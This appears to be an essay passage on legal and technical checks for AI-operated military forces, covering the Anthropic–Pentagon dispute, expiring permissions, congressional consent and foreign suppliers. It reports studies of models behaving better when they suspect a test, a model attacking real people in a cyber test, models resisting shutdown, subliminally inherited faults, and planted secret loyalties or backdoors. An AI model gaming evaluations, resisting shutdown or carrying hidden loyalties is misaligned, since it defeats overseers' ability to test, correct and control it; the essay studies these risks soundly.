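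The remedies work against each other. Strict obedience to the commander reduces the chance that machines will pursue aims of their own, but it gives the commander more power to misuse them. Machines that weigh every order are harder to misuse but have more room to act on bad judgement. Even a force that seldom refuses orders could have faulty aims that have not yet conflicted with those orders.

One way to ease the conflict is to let a machine refuse orders but never act on its own authority. If ordered to arrest Congress, it would refuse and report the order, but it would not arrest the general. Its power would resemble that of a minority under a two-thirds rule, which could have blocked an army but not raised one. The ability to refuse would still be a serious weakness in battle if an enemy learned how to trigger it.

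The two dangers can also occur together. A plotter who replaced his soldiers with machines would lose the people most likely to notice if the machines stopped following his orders, so he might take power and then lose it to the machines.

### Who may restrict a military AI system?

If a developer can limit what a military AI system does through training and contract terms, someone has to decide whether it may. The Pentagon and Anthropic went to court over a version of this question in 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog summary of the appeals court's opinion, recounts the dispute. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work, but its contracts still ruled out two uses of Claude, "lethal autonomous warfare" and mass spying on Americans. In January, Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts.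 On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and the company refused on the 26th.

On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk. Three days later his department ordered Anthropic's products out of its systems within 180 days. The government more often gives this label to companies it suspects of ties to hostile governments, according to *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* (Croxton, 2026).

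On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one against Anthropic's challenge to its designation as a supply chain risk, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). (The government now also calls the Department of Defense the Department of War.) The majority found "ample support" for the department's view that keeping Claude in its systems was a national-security risk (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). It accepted Anthropic's ability to influence its own models as part of that risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In August, a federal court in California had ruled against a parallel designation under a different law, calling it unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

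On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of bad motive, and that he had skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). It also warned that companies could be punished for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). On 20 November, Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) called a rehearing likely because the court had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

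The department's underlying concern is reasonable. No general would want a supplier who could disable a regiment during a battle or quietly change which orders it followed. The secret loyalties that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe would come from that kind of access. Anthropic is also unelected, which makes its terms an odd place to keep a country's safeguards against its own army.

But a contract that forbids a use is different from a hidden power to alter the system, and the department knew about the prohibitions when it demanded their removal. These prohibitions were also among the few limits on military AI that the Secretary could not rewrite by himself. Their weakness was that a government can replace a supplier that refuses, as long as another will accept its terms. Pulteney saw the same weakness in relying on honest officers.

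"Any lawful use" is a weak limit on autonomous weapons because there is little law on them. As of late 2026, most of the detailed rules were in Directive 3000.09, written by the same department that wanted to use the weapons.

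## Would expiring terms suit AI-operated forces better than they suited soldiers?

Virginia's four-year limit on enlistment, George Mason's two-year mutiny act and Thomas Jefferson's automatic disbandment were all lapse rules, which end something on a set date unless somebody renews it. Much of the burden would have fallen on generals, who would have lost trained men and had to replace them. Using machines removes most of that burden, so expiry dates may be the part of the early proposals that best suits an AI-operated force. It is less clear that a replacement model would be free of the old one's faults, or that anyone would examine the system closely before renewing it.

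### Three deadlines in modern terms

| Original rule | What it would have ended | AI equivalent | What would end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia's four-year enlistment | One soldier's duty to serve | A fixed service term for each model version | That version's permission to run military machines |
| Jefferson's disbandment | A regiment's existence, when its pay ran out | Authority that ends with its funding | A fleet's permission to operate |
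| Mason's two-year mutiny act | Officers' power to punish soldiers | Operating rules that expire | Permission for each kind of mission |

These equivalents extrapolate from the old texts. They are not American law, and the fleets in the examples below are invented.

A permission could be a digital file with an end date, signed with a secret key. Before each mission, the machine's control software would check the file and keep the machine on the ground if the signature was invalid or the date had passed. Web browsers similarly check the end dates on websites' security certificates.

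The operating rules would need careful drafting, because an expiry date checks the force only if it ends permission to use the drones, rather than a limit on their use. An expired mutiny act would have left soldiers armed but undisciplined, and a careless rule could have a similar effect on drones. Suppose Congress requires a human operator to approve each shot, and the requirement expires on 1 May. The drones may then fire without approval from 2 May. If Congress instead permits the drones to fly until 1 May, on condition that an operator approves each shot, they may not fly at all from 2 May.

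A fixed term for each model version would restrict an army less than it seems to. In a January strategy memorandum, the Department of War (2026) told its AI office to have the latest models in use within 30 days of public release, because it "cannot be working off models that are months or years old." An army that replaced its models this often would never keep one long enough to reach a four-year limit. Virginia's limit had a similar gap, since soldiers could re-enlist each time their terms ended.

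The rule would have no effect unless every updated version needed a new permission instead of automatically keeping the previous one. Inspectors could tell whether a model had changed by comparing digital fingerprints of its weights, the numbers set during training. They would also have to track the operators' standing instructions, because new instructions can change a model's behavior without changing its weights.

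The department would probably resist having to stop at every update. In the same memorandum, it listed testing and certification among the "blockers" it wanted to remove, and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." It also created a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. The board could therefore waive an expiry rule that existed only in a departmental directive.

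Tying authority to funding would matter more for machines than it did for soldiers. Soldiers need pay every month, so an army without money eventually shrinks. A drone costs little to store once the army has bought it, and the Constitution's two-year limit on army funding may not cover equipment. Congress could refuse all new money and the existing fleet would still be there. Under a clause like Jefferson's, the fleet's permissions would expire with the money Congress had voted to operate it. The clause would keep its old defect, though, because a dispute over an unrelated part of the budget could ground the whole fleet.

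### What an expiry would cost

Nobody suffers hardship when a drone's permission ends. Engineers who get a new model working on one drone can copy it to the others of the same type, whereas a regiment that lost 300 men a year had to recruit 300 more.

Under short enlistments, the soldiers who objected most would have left first. An expiry date for AI-operated forces would also avoid this problem, because it would take the machines out of service regardless of how they respond to orders.

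The loss of experience that George Washington complained about should be smaller with AI, because the army can keep records of a model's missions and use them to train the next version. But the people who work with a model learn where it tends to go wrong, and some of that knowledge stops being useful each time the model changes.

The Pentagon's removal of Anthropic's model Claude, which began in March 2026, gives some idea of how hard it is to replace a military AI system. Under Secretary Emil Michael said on 10 September that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved to other companies' models, and that soldiers using the Maven targeting system preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He had a strong reason to say so, because his department was defending the ban in court. The department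 missed its end-of-August target because so many systems contained Claude, but it had stopped using Anthropic's products by early October, according to a Korean report based on the BBC's (정 2026, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*).

Seven months is quick for replacing an army but slow for meeting an annual deadline. An army that knew every permission would expire would have reason to build systems that made the model easy to change. The January memorandum already calls for this, for the sake of speed. Michael said that relying on one model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute with Anthropic. Regular expiry dates might have exposed the mistake earlier, because someone would have had to ask what would replace Claude if the department did not renew it.

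### A fleet that expires in quarters

Suppose an army has 1,200 drones in four groups of 300, and each group has a one-year permission to fly. The permissions expire at the end of March, June, September and December, one group at a time. The table shows how many drones could still fly if renewals stopped on 1 January. The last column shows the same count if each permission lasted four years and one group's expired every December.

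| Time since renewals stopped | One-year permissions | Four-year permissions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 900 | 1,200 |
| 6 months | 600 | 1,200 |
| 9 months | 300 | 1,200 |
| 1 year | 0 | 900 |
| 2 years | 0 | 600 |
| 4 years | 0 | 0 |

More generally, if a fleet of *N* machines has permissions of length *T* that end at evenly spread dates, it takes

*T* × (1 − *M*/*N*)

for the fleet to fall to *M* machines once renewals stop. Say a government that has lost an election needs 400 of the 1,200 drones to hold the capital. With four-year permissions it could hold on for two years and eight months, and with one-year permissions for eight months. With thirty-day permissions it would have 20 days.

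The clearest reason expiring terms suit machines better than they suited soldiers is that the terms can be shorter. Thirty-day permissions for drones are feasible, whereas no general could run an army on thirty-day enlistments. Even a 20-day term would be far too long to stop a coup that takes an afternoon, but it would hinder people who had to keep using the fleet for weeks or months afterwards.

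Dividing the fleet also makes a threat to refuse renewal more believable. Parliament could only let its mutiny act expire for the whole army, but whoever renews the drones' permissions could refuse one group, lose a quarter of the fleet for a while, and still have 900 drones to defend the country.

If all 1,200 drones run the same model, a fault that inspectors find in one of the four groups will also be in the other three. To prevent this, the army could give each group a different version and retire one version at a time. But most of the fleet would then run versions older than the newest model, which the department has told its staff to avoid.

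### Is the replacement a new recruit?

A man who enlisted in 1794 had grown up separately from the man he replaced, but a new model often shares its early training with the model it replaces. Developers commonly make a new version by training an existing base model further, so any fault in the base can pass to every version they build on it.

Faults may also pass through training data that looks harmless, an effect that Cloud and colleagues described in 2025 as subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) recounts how researchers told one model to be obsessed with cats while it continued lists of numbers. They removed everything except the numbers from its output and trained a second model on them. When asked for its favourite animal, the second model sometimes answered with cats.

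Models can also pass on more serious traits than a liking for cats. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher model to give harmful answers. Student models that learned from it on harmless prompts picked up some of its bad behaviour. The effect was stronger when the student wrote all the practice text and the teacher only scored it than when the student copied the teacher's answers. An army that let an outgoing model grade its successor's practice missions would be taking a similar risk.

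Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) measured how much the family relationship matters in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They gave small teacher models a favourite animal, trained student models on numbers the teachers generated, and compared them with control students whose teachers had no favourite.

| How the student was related to the teacher | Runs in which its preference rose above every control's | Typical (median) rise in those runs |
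|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

Replacing a model with one from a different base should reduce the risk a good deal, though not eliminate it, because a more distantly related model inherits much less.

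Researchers seriously dispute how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues call it fragile. It disappeared when they retrained the whole model instead of using LoRA, a method that trains only a small layer of added adjustments. It also depended on the wording around the question. In one setting, a student model gave wolves as its answer 50 per cent of the time under the system instructions it had trained with and 13 per cent of the time without them, compared with 9 per cent before training. Tang and colleagues found the effect after retraining a whole model, so it cannot be purely a product of LoRA. All three 2026 studies used models far smaller than the leading ones, and none shows how a fault in a military system would pass to its successor.

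Inspectors would probably check a successor for the faults they had found in its predecessor, but that may be too narrow a check. In tests with 30 colour preferences, *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a student model could gain more of a related preference than of the teacher model's own. By analogy, the successor to a model that fired too readily might pass every test on firing but pursue too readily.

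Inherited faults can be easy to repair, at least in experiments, but someone has to know about them first. Askin and colleagues found that a little training on good examples from almost any subject, or from a well-behaved teacher model, restored good behaviour.

An army could also buy its next model from another company, as the Pentagon did. That is closer to recruiting new soldiers, though different companies' models still resemble each other. Earlier research, cited in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026), found that models from different companies choose the same wrong answers more often than their error rates would predict. Tieman and Markou compared 38 models by how well their answers to ordinary questions compressed together, a rough measure of whether they produce text in the same way. Pairs that differed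 more on this measure shared fewer mistakes, although the link was modest.

When groups of five models answered exam-style questions by majority vote, groups whose models were chosen for their differences gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than other, equally capable groups. The result may not hold for machines carrying out missions, but it suggests that a renewal rule should require a measured difference between old and new models, because changing suppliers doesn't guarantee that the new models will differ much from the old.

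### Testing a model that suspects a test

Whoever decides on a renewal will want to test the model first, but testing is a weak safeguard if the model behaves better when it suspects a test. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government research body, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let people catch a misbehaving AI system are weakening. Its researchers Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that some are weakening faster than they had expected. The Chinese news site ifeng reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that in 96 per cent of runs in one test before the release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered whether it was being evaluated.

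There is also some early evidence that models behave differently when they suspect a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the forum writer peralice (2026) gave another Anthropic model a task with a tempting way to cheat. The model cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when an added line told it that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line reduced the previous version's rate only from 57 to 53 per cent. This was a couple of days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

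Models from more than one company show test awareness. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports a research lab's finding that test awareness in Chinese models rose from almost none to near American levels within a few months.

A fall from 34 to 7 per cent would not by itself let a bad model through. If inspectors ran the announced test 50 times and the runs were independent, the chance of seeing at least one case of cheating would be

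1 − 0.93⁵⁰ ≈ 0.97.

They would find the fault but underestimate its frequency by a factor of nearly five, and might renew the permission because of that low estimate. A model that behaved perfectly whenever a run looked like a test would be much worse, because no number of announced runs would reveal its faults.

When an AI system's term is up for renewal, a failed test should count for more than a passed one. During a cyber test at the British institute in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real, uninvolved people. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) repeated the situation in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on bad grounds, that its targets were not real. The paper recommends treating such behaviour as important evidence of a fault anyway. Otherwise a supplier could excuse any failure by arguing that the model knew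 it was only a test.

Inspectors could rely more on records of real missions, where a model has less reason to suspect a test. These records would be good evidence about how the machines navigate or choose targets, but would reveal very little about how they would respond to an order to arrest members of Congress, because nobody gives such an order in a normal year.

### Habit and the enemy's calendar

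Britain's yearly Mutiny Acts became routine, and permissions for machines could become routine much faster. With thirty-day terms, four groups of drones would need about 49 renewals a year. No legislature would examine each one, and busy officials would be tempted to automate the renewals. If they did, the permissions would no longer lapse unless someone chose to end them.

Short terms limit how long a rogue force can operate, but they make each renewal seem less important. One answer would be to let officials issue thirty-day permissions only while a yearly authority remains in force. The yearly decision would then be rare enough for people to argue about, and refusing to renew the authority would still ground the fleet within a month.

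Even a yearly decision could become a formality once the army depended on the machines. If a border's defense relied mostly on drones, few people would vote to ground them because of a doubtful test result. Keeping a second model ready would help, since a flawed model could then be replaced without grounding the drones.

An enemy could plan around a known expiry date, as the British in Boston might have done when Washington's enlistments ran out in 1775. If all 1,200 drones in a force lost their permissions at the same time, a hostile power would know when to attack, and could try to delay the renewal by stirring up a political quarrel. If the permissions expired in groups of 300 on different dates, it could hope to ground only one group at a time. Secret dates would reveal even less, but the public could not check whether anyone had met them.

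The enemy could also jam the signals that carry new permissions. The army could guard against this by sending each 30-day permission while the old one still had 15 days left. The enemy would then have to cut a drone off for at least 15 days to ground it.

Some machines should not stop completely when their permission expires. A ship's crew could die if a gun that shoots down incoming missiles switched off during an attack, so an expired permission might leave it able to fire only at missiles. A government that wanted to avoid the deadline would then have a reason to describe more of its weapons as defensive. The conventions' limits on armies "in time of peace" had the same kind of weakness, because they depended on what counted as peace. Copying Virginia's exception for wartime enlistments would bring that weakness back. A single extension of, say, 90 days would be harder to abuse than an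 exception for the length of a war.

### Who switches it off?

Some models have acted to avoid shutdown in tests, though Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that clearer instructions removed the behaviour in follow-up tests and that the evidence for a general tendency is limited. A lapse rule should not depend on whether models have this tendency. If the model itself checks the date and controls whether it stops, the rule will fail whenever the model does not comply, which is when the rule is most needed.

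Separate, simpler hardware that the model cannot alter should therefore check the dates and cut power to the weapons or motors when a permission ends. People could also withhold fuel, ammunition and repairs. None of this would help if a plotter controlled the hardware or held the key used to sign permissions, since he could issue his own. Someone outside the chain of command would have to hold the key.

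### What carries over from the enlistment limit

Supporters of short enlistments, such as William Blackstone, wanted soldiers to return to civilian life. An AI model has no civilian life to return to, so replacing models every month instead of every four years would not bring the force any closer to the public.

The operators, engineers and permission-signing officials who remain in an AI-operated force could still have such ties. Limiting how long they serve might do more for Blackstone's purpose than any limit on models, because each of these few people would control a great deal.

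The soldier's freedom to decline another term does not carry over either. With machines, the choice belongs entirely to whoever grants the renewal.

Expiring terms also force a decision about AI-operated forces, and they do so more effectively than they did with soldiers. Someone must sign the renewal by a known date or the machines stop. If a fleet's permissions last only a short time, refusing to renew them could ground it within weeks, and officials could restore it almost as quickly if the refusal proved to be a mistake. But if the general who commands the fleet also decides on renewal, he will approve it.

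## Would rules requiring Congress's consent suit AI-operated forces better?

Congress is the obvious body to decide instead of the general. In 1788 four conventions wanted a two-thirds or three-fourths vote in Congress before the country could keep an army in peacetime. New York also wanted Congress's consent before a President led troops in person, and North Carolina wanted a two-thirds vote before the government brought in foreign troops. A 2026 Senate bill contains a rule for autonomous weapons that is close to the one for peacetime armies. The modern versions of the other two rules below, and the worked examples, are extrapolations.

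### A bill that would make Congress vote

The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand of New York introduced on 2 June, would bar the Department of Defense from developing, buying or using autonomous weapons, with a list of exceptions. For any other autonomous weapon, the Secretary of Defense would have to ask Congress and explain why the mission needs the weapon and where and when it would operate. The department could field it only after Congress passed a joint resolution "specifically naming the system and the authorized mission set."

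A joint resolution of this kind is an ordinary law, which needs a simple majority in each house and the President's signature. The permission would end after three years unless Congress renewed it the same way, so the bill combines a consent rule with a lapse rule. The bill would apply in both war and peace, so a majority could not escape it by saying that the country was at war. That claim would have been easy to make in 2026, when the United States was fighting Iran.

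The procedure would push Congress to decide quickly. A committee that had not acted within 20 days would lose control of the resolution, the Senate could debate it for ten hours at most, and nobody could amend it. The Senate normally needs 60 of its 100 members to end debate on a bill. Gillibrand's procedure bypasses that requirement, so approving an autonomous weapon would take fewer Senate votes than passing most laws. The department's reasons would also go in a classified annex, which would make it hard for voters to judge their members' votes.

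Most of the other proposals leave the decision with the department. Five senators introduced bills on military AI in May and June, according to Just Security. Adam Schiff's bill would set standards for design and testing, according to The Debrief's *We Must Act Now*. Elissa Slotkin's would restrict autonomous weapons but let the Secretary waive the restrictions for renewable one-year periods, with notice to Congress, according to Congress.wiki's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026*. The Senate Armed Services Committee chose to write the Pentagon's own review process into law, and the House version deferred to the Pentagon even more, according to the Arms Control Association.

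These approaches differ mainly in what happens if Congress does nothing. Without a new law, the department can field an autonomous weapon after its own review. On 5 June President Trump ordered the department to rewrite, within 90 days, the directive that governs this review (Small Wars Journal, 2026). The table is based on the assumption that all 435 representatives and 100 senators vote, and that the Vice President breaks ties in the weapon's favour.

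| Rule | If Congress does nothing | Votes needed to field the weapon | Votes needed to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department's own review | The weapon can operate | None, once there is money | 290 representatives and 67 senators, if the President vetoes a ban |
| Gillibrand's bill | It cannot operate | 218 representatives and 50 senators | 218 representatives or 51 senators |
| Two-thirds rule | It cannot operate | 290 representatives and 67 senators | 146 representatives or 34 senators |

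Requiring Congress's approval at all would have a larger effect than raising the required majority to two-thirds. Opponents of a weapon the President wants may now need two-thirds of both houses to stop it, but under the bill they would need about half of one house.

### What would Congress be counting?

When Congress enlarged the army in 1792, it voted for regiments of 960 men. It still sets the number of service members every year, and the U.S. House of Representatives' text of the 2027 defence act does so too. That text also limits how far the military may reduce its fleet of MQ-9 Reaper drones. Congress can evidently regulate the number of machines as well, although this provision restricts reductions rather than increases.

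Gillibrand's bill doesn't limit numbers, so Congress could approve a type of drone when the army has 50 of them and find three years later that it has 50,000. To vote on the size of an AI-operated force, Congress would need a unit of measurement, and each obvious unit has a weakness.

| Unit | How auditors could check it | How the force could grow anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Armed machines | Visit depots and compare purchase records | New software makes each machine more capable |
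| Running copies of a model | Read the computers' logs | One copy directs more machines, or extra copies start after the audit |
| Computing capacity | Count chips and measure electricity use | A more efficient model runs more copies on the same chips |

Suppose an army has *V* armed machines and computing capacity *C*. Each running copy of its model uses *c* of that capacity and can direct *k* machines. The number of machines that can fight at once is then the smaller of

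*V* and *k* × *C* / *c*.

If an army has 1,000 armed drones and enough computers to run 400 copies of an AI, each directing two drones, 800 drones can fight. If an update halves the computing each copy needs, the same computers can run 800 copies, enough to direct 1,600 drones. Since the army has only 1,000, the number that can fight rises from 800 to 1,000.

Copying software after Congress votes cannot enlarge a force beyond its number of armed machines, so armed machines are the best unit to count for a force that fights with drones or vehicles. This count still has gaps, because a soldier can turn a delivery drone into a weapon by attaching a grenade. A force that attacks computer networks has no vehicles to count. Its only physical limit is computing capacity, but the same computers might process payroll and carry out an attack on the same day.

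Counting the machines would not reveal changes in what they can do. Gillibrand's bill requires the department to report substantial changes to the algorithms of exempt defensive weapons, but has no matching requirement for the weapons Congress approves, whose software could change completely within the three years. A new vote for every update would be impractical for a department that wants the latest models within 30 days. Congress could instead require a new vote only when an update gave a weapon a new mission or removed a step that needed human approval.

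Somebody outside the department would have to check all this, and Congress has its own auditors in the Government Accountability Office. Forethought, the research organisation that published Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's report on coups, argues in *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* that the office needs more capacity to audit AI in national security. It adds that legislatures often lack access to such work. It also argues that AI systems are in principle easier to audit than people, because they create records automatically and write out their reasoning. That advantage may not last, because the British institute found that models are becoming harder to monitor.

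### Forces the vote would miss

Gillibrand's bill binds only the Department of Defense. Border agents, federal police and state forces could use the same machines without a vote in Congress, and a President who wanted to use them against Americans might prefer a police agency. The department could also argue that the bill doesn't apply when a contractor guards a base with its own armed drones, because the company is using the weapon. A rule covering every armed machine operated with federal money would close part of this gap, though states could still buy their own.

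The bill would also not require Congress to vote on AI systems that do the work of officers, such as one that plans an operation and sends orders to soldiers, because these systems are not weapons. If a system like this supported lethal targeting, a senior official would have to approve it and Congress would get 15 days' notice or, in extraordinary circumstances, notice within 48 hours after deployment. Forethought thinks such general-purpose systems could eventually command entire battalions, and no specific rules cover them yet.

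The exception for semi-autonomous weapons is broad, although the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026 Section-by-Section Analysis* (2026), from Senator Gillibrand's office, calls the exceptions narrow. These weapons attack only single targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected, so an army could have 10,000 drones without any vote, provided an operator chose the targets.

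However, the exception does not cover a weapon with any mode intended for autonomous use. A software update that removed the operator from those 10,000 drones would make them illegal until Congress approved them. This improves on a rule based on the number of machines, because the update would not change that number, but enforcement still depends on someone noticing the update.

### Could a minority leave the country undefended?

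Thomas Hartley's objection to minority rule looks weaker for an AI-operated force, because a mistaken refusal would do less harm. Had a minority blocked the frontier bill in 1792, only a small, badly beaten army and the militia would have defended the settlers. If 34 senators blocked an AI-operated force in 2026, the country would still have the rest of its military. This might no longer be true once machines had replaced most of the soldiers.

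A refusal might also be easier to reverse if the machines were already built, since they could fly again within days of a new vote. If Congress had refused to let anyone build them, production would take at least as long as an eighteenth-century recruiting drive. Congress could avoid that delay by letting the army build the machines and keep them in storage, but this would leave a large force that a plotter could switch on.

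Attacks may come faster too. In September, critics told a hearing in Washington that AI targeting may outpace people's ability to check it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). A consent rule would not slow an approved force in battle, because Congress would not vote on individual shots. The danger is that a new kind of attack could call for a force Congress has not approved.

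Gillibrand's answer, like Brutus's in 1788, is to list the uses that a country cannot do without. Her exceptions let supervised autonomous weapons protect bases and crewed ships, aircraft or vehicles against attacks that are very fast or very numerous. These weapons may fire only at objects such as missiles and drones, not at people. The exceptions do not clearly cover defending a city. They do not cover a counterattack, so the military would have to counterattack with semi-autonomous weapons and soldiers until Congress voted.

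The earlier test for a two-thirds rule compared the harm of an unneeded army with the harm of lacking a needed one. An unneeded AI-operated force could be more harmful than an unneeded army, because there might be nobody in it to refuse an unlawful order. If it were nine times as harmful as lacking a needed force, the rule would be worth having as long as more than a tenth of the disputed forces were unneeded. That favours a two-thirds rule while human soldiers can do the work of a blocked force. Once they cannot, wrongly blocking a force could do enormous harm.

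Combining a two-thirds rule with three-year permissions would make the problem worse. Suppose each renewal had a 90 per cent chance of winning two-thirds in both houses, independently of the others. The chance of winning four in a row would be

0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66.

An army could hardly plan its defence around a force with a one-in-three chance of losing its permission within 12 years. A third of the Senate could also demand favours at every renewal, and its bargaining power would grow as the army came to depend on the machines.

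### Can one person command a whole force?

George Mason feared a President leading troops personally devoted to him, but did not object to one who gave orders from a distance. Distance offers much less protection with an AI-operated force, because a President could direct every machine from a desk. New York's proposed limit would not apply in that case, since it covered only an army in the field.

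Distance seemed safer in 1788 because a President would have needed officers to pass on his orders. Suppose that everyone in command directs five people. Between a commander and 3,125 soldiers there are then four ranks of officers, with

5 + 25 + 125 + 625 = 780

officers in all. Any of them could delay or refuse the part of an order that went through him. In South Korea in 2024, several commanders refused orders after the president declared martial law, which Forethought thinks probably prevented a greater catastrophe. If AI systems did the work of the 780 officers and the soldiers, the commander could do without all of them.

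Nobody could run the American military this way in 2026. Even the robot command that the Senate committee proposed would use its machines "through other combatant commands," according to the Arms Control Association, so several generals would share control of them. But that is an organisational choice that a later Secretary or Congress could change.

Most of the 2026 bills would do little about this danger because they mainly aim to keep a human in charge, which helps when a machine misjudges a target but not when that human misuses the force. A House bill described in Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) would require human oversight or approval of any intentionally lethal use, but a general attempting a coup could give that approval himself. Gillibrand's bill requires a clearly identified human decision-maker or chain of decision-makers, so one person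 could satisfy it.

Forethought suggests limits that fit the danger better, such as capping the amount of autonomous force one person can command, requiring several people to authorise its use, and geofencing, which confines machines to a permitted area. These limits would apply to generals as well as Presidents, so they would answer George Nicholas's objection that a general could be as dangerous as a President.

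A modern version of the New York rule might let one person send out up to 100 armed machines, require a second person's approval for more, and require Congress's consent for any large deployment inside the United States. Auditors could test the 100-machine limit by trying to launch one more with a single person's credentials. They would also have to check who could dismiss the second person, since a President with that power would soon find a replacement who agreed. Geofencing, which uses software to keep machines inside a set area, is harder to rely on because an enemy can fake location signals and anyone who controls the software can redraw the boundary.

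Congress might not be able to impose such limits on a President by ordinary law, because the Constitution makes him commander in chief. The conventions avoided this problem by proposing constitutional amendments. A law governing how every military machine accepts orders would probably be easier to defend in court than one aimed at the President, but he could still challenge it.

Mason's opponents had a good case as long as a President depended on officers. If machines replaced those officers, a rule on personal command would matter much more than it would have in 1788.

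### Are AI suppliers like foreign troops?

Foreign troops worried Americans because they had no ties to the people around them and might be loyal to someone else. An AI system from abroad could raise the same worry. Congress has already gone further than North Carolina's two-thirds rule for hostile countries, and it did so through an ordinary law. The defence act signed in December 2025 bars the department from using AI systems from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or systems under foreign control, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*.

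Allies are a harder case, as the French were at Yorktown. Both houses' drafts of the 2027 act included a joint programme with Israel on AI, autonomous systems and other technology. Negotiators were expected to drop it, according to Anadolu Agency's *US lawmakers set to drop controversial Israel defense integration plan* (2026). Dropping it would not forbid the department to buy Israeli systems, but under a rule like North Carolina's, the department could not bring them in unless two-thirds of both houses agreed.

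Foreign AI models differ from foreign troops in several ways. A model is harder to notice than a regiment arriving by ship, because it arrives as a file, perhaps inside a product that the army already uses. Copies of it can also stay after the contract ends, when soldiers would go home. Large software systems usually contain some foreign code, so a rule based on origin would need either an arbitrary cut-off or a great many votes.

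A supplier's nationality is also a poor guide to a model's loyalty, because an American company could plant a secret loyalty as easily as a foreign company could. Who can change the model after delivery matters more. If the army runs a copy on its own computers, the supplier may have no further access, although any loyalty it planted in training would remain. If the model runs on the supplier's servers, the supplier could replace it overnight.

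A rule could therefore require Congress's consent whenever anyone outside the government can alter or switch off a model that runs weapons. Auditors could check who holds the model's weights, who can install updates and who can disable the system, but they have no dependable way to tell whether the model has been made to secretly serve someone's interests.

Gillibrand's bill would require suppliers of the most advanced models to report theft or tampering within 72 hours, and to report a backdoor, a hidden way of getting control, within seven days. The department would then have seven days to tell Congress. This would help against outsiders who interfered with a model, but a supplier that had planted the backdoor itself would be unlikely to report it.

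In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon treated the company's influence over its own models as a security risk and acted without a vote in Congress. A consent rule would give Congress a say in such decisions. Requiring a two-thirds vote seems unwise, because 34 senators from states with rival suppliers could block a contract for commercial reasons.

### The case for an ordinary majority

Someone who shares the conventions' fear of standing armies could still prefer a simple majority for AI-operated forces. If such a force needed Congress's approval and lost it after three years, as in Gillibrand's bill, both houses would have to keep renewing it, and either could end it by not acting. That would achieve much of what the conventions wanted without letting a third of one house block a force that the country needs.

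Congress also has frequent opportunities to act. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends military money for a single year, although the Constitution allows two. But these yearly votes cover everything at once. A member who opposes one drone fleet has to vote on a bill of more than a trillion dollars that also pays the soldiers. A continuing resolution, a stopgap law that mostly carries earlier funding forward, funded the military for all of fiscal 2025. A separate vote on each weapon would force members to take a position on it.

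Ordinary laws are also much easier to correct than the Constitution, which matters because any definition of an autonomous weapon written in 2026 will probably need changing within a few years. A later Congress could repeal such a law, but both houses would have to agree, so either house could normally block repeal.

A simple majority would be a weak check if the President's party controlled both houses. Its members might approve whatever force he asked for, or repeal the requirement in the next defence act. A two-thirds rule would help most in that situation, because one party seldom holds two-thirds of either house.

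But Congress could not create a lasting two-thirds rule by ordinary law, since a later majority could repeal it. A lasting rule would take a constitutional amendment, which is much harder to pass and would have to define an AI-operated force in words that still made sense decades later. The delegates of 1788 did not need to define "soldier" because the term was already well understood.
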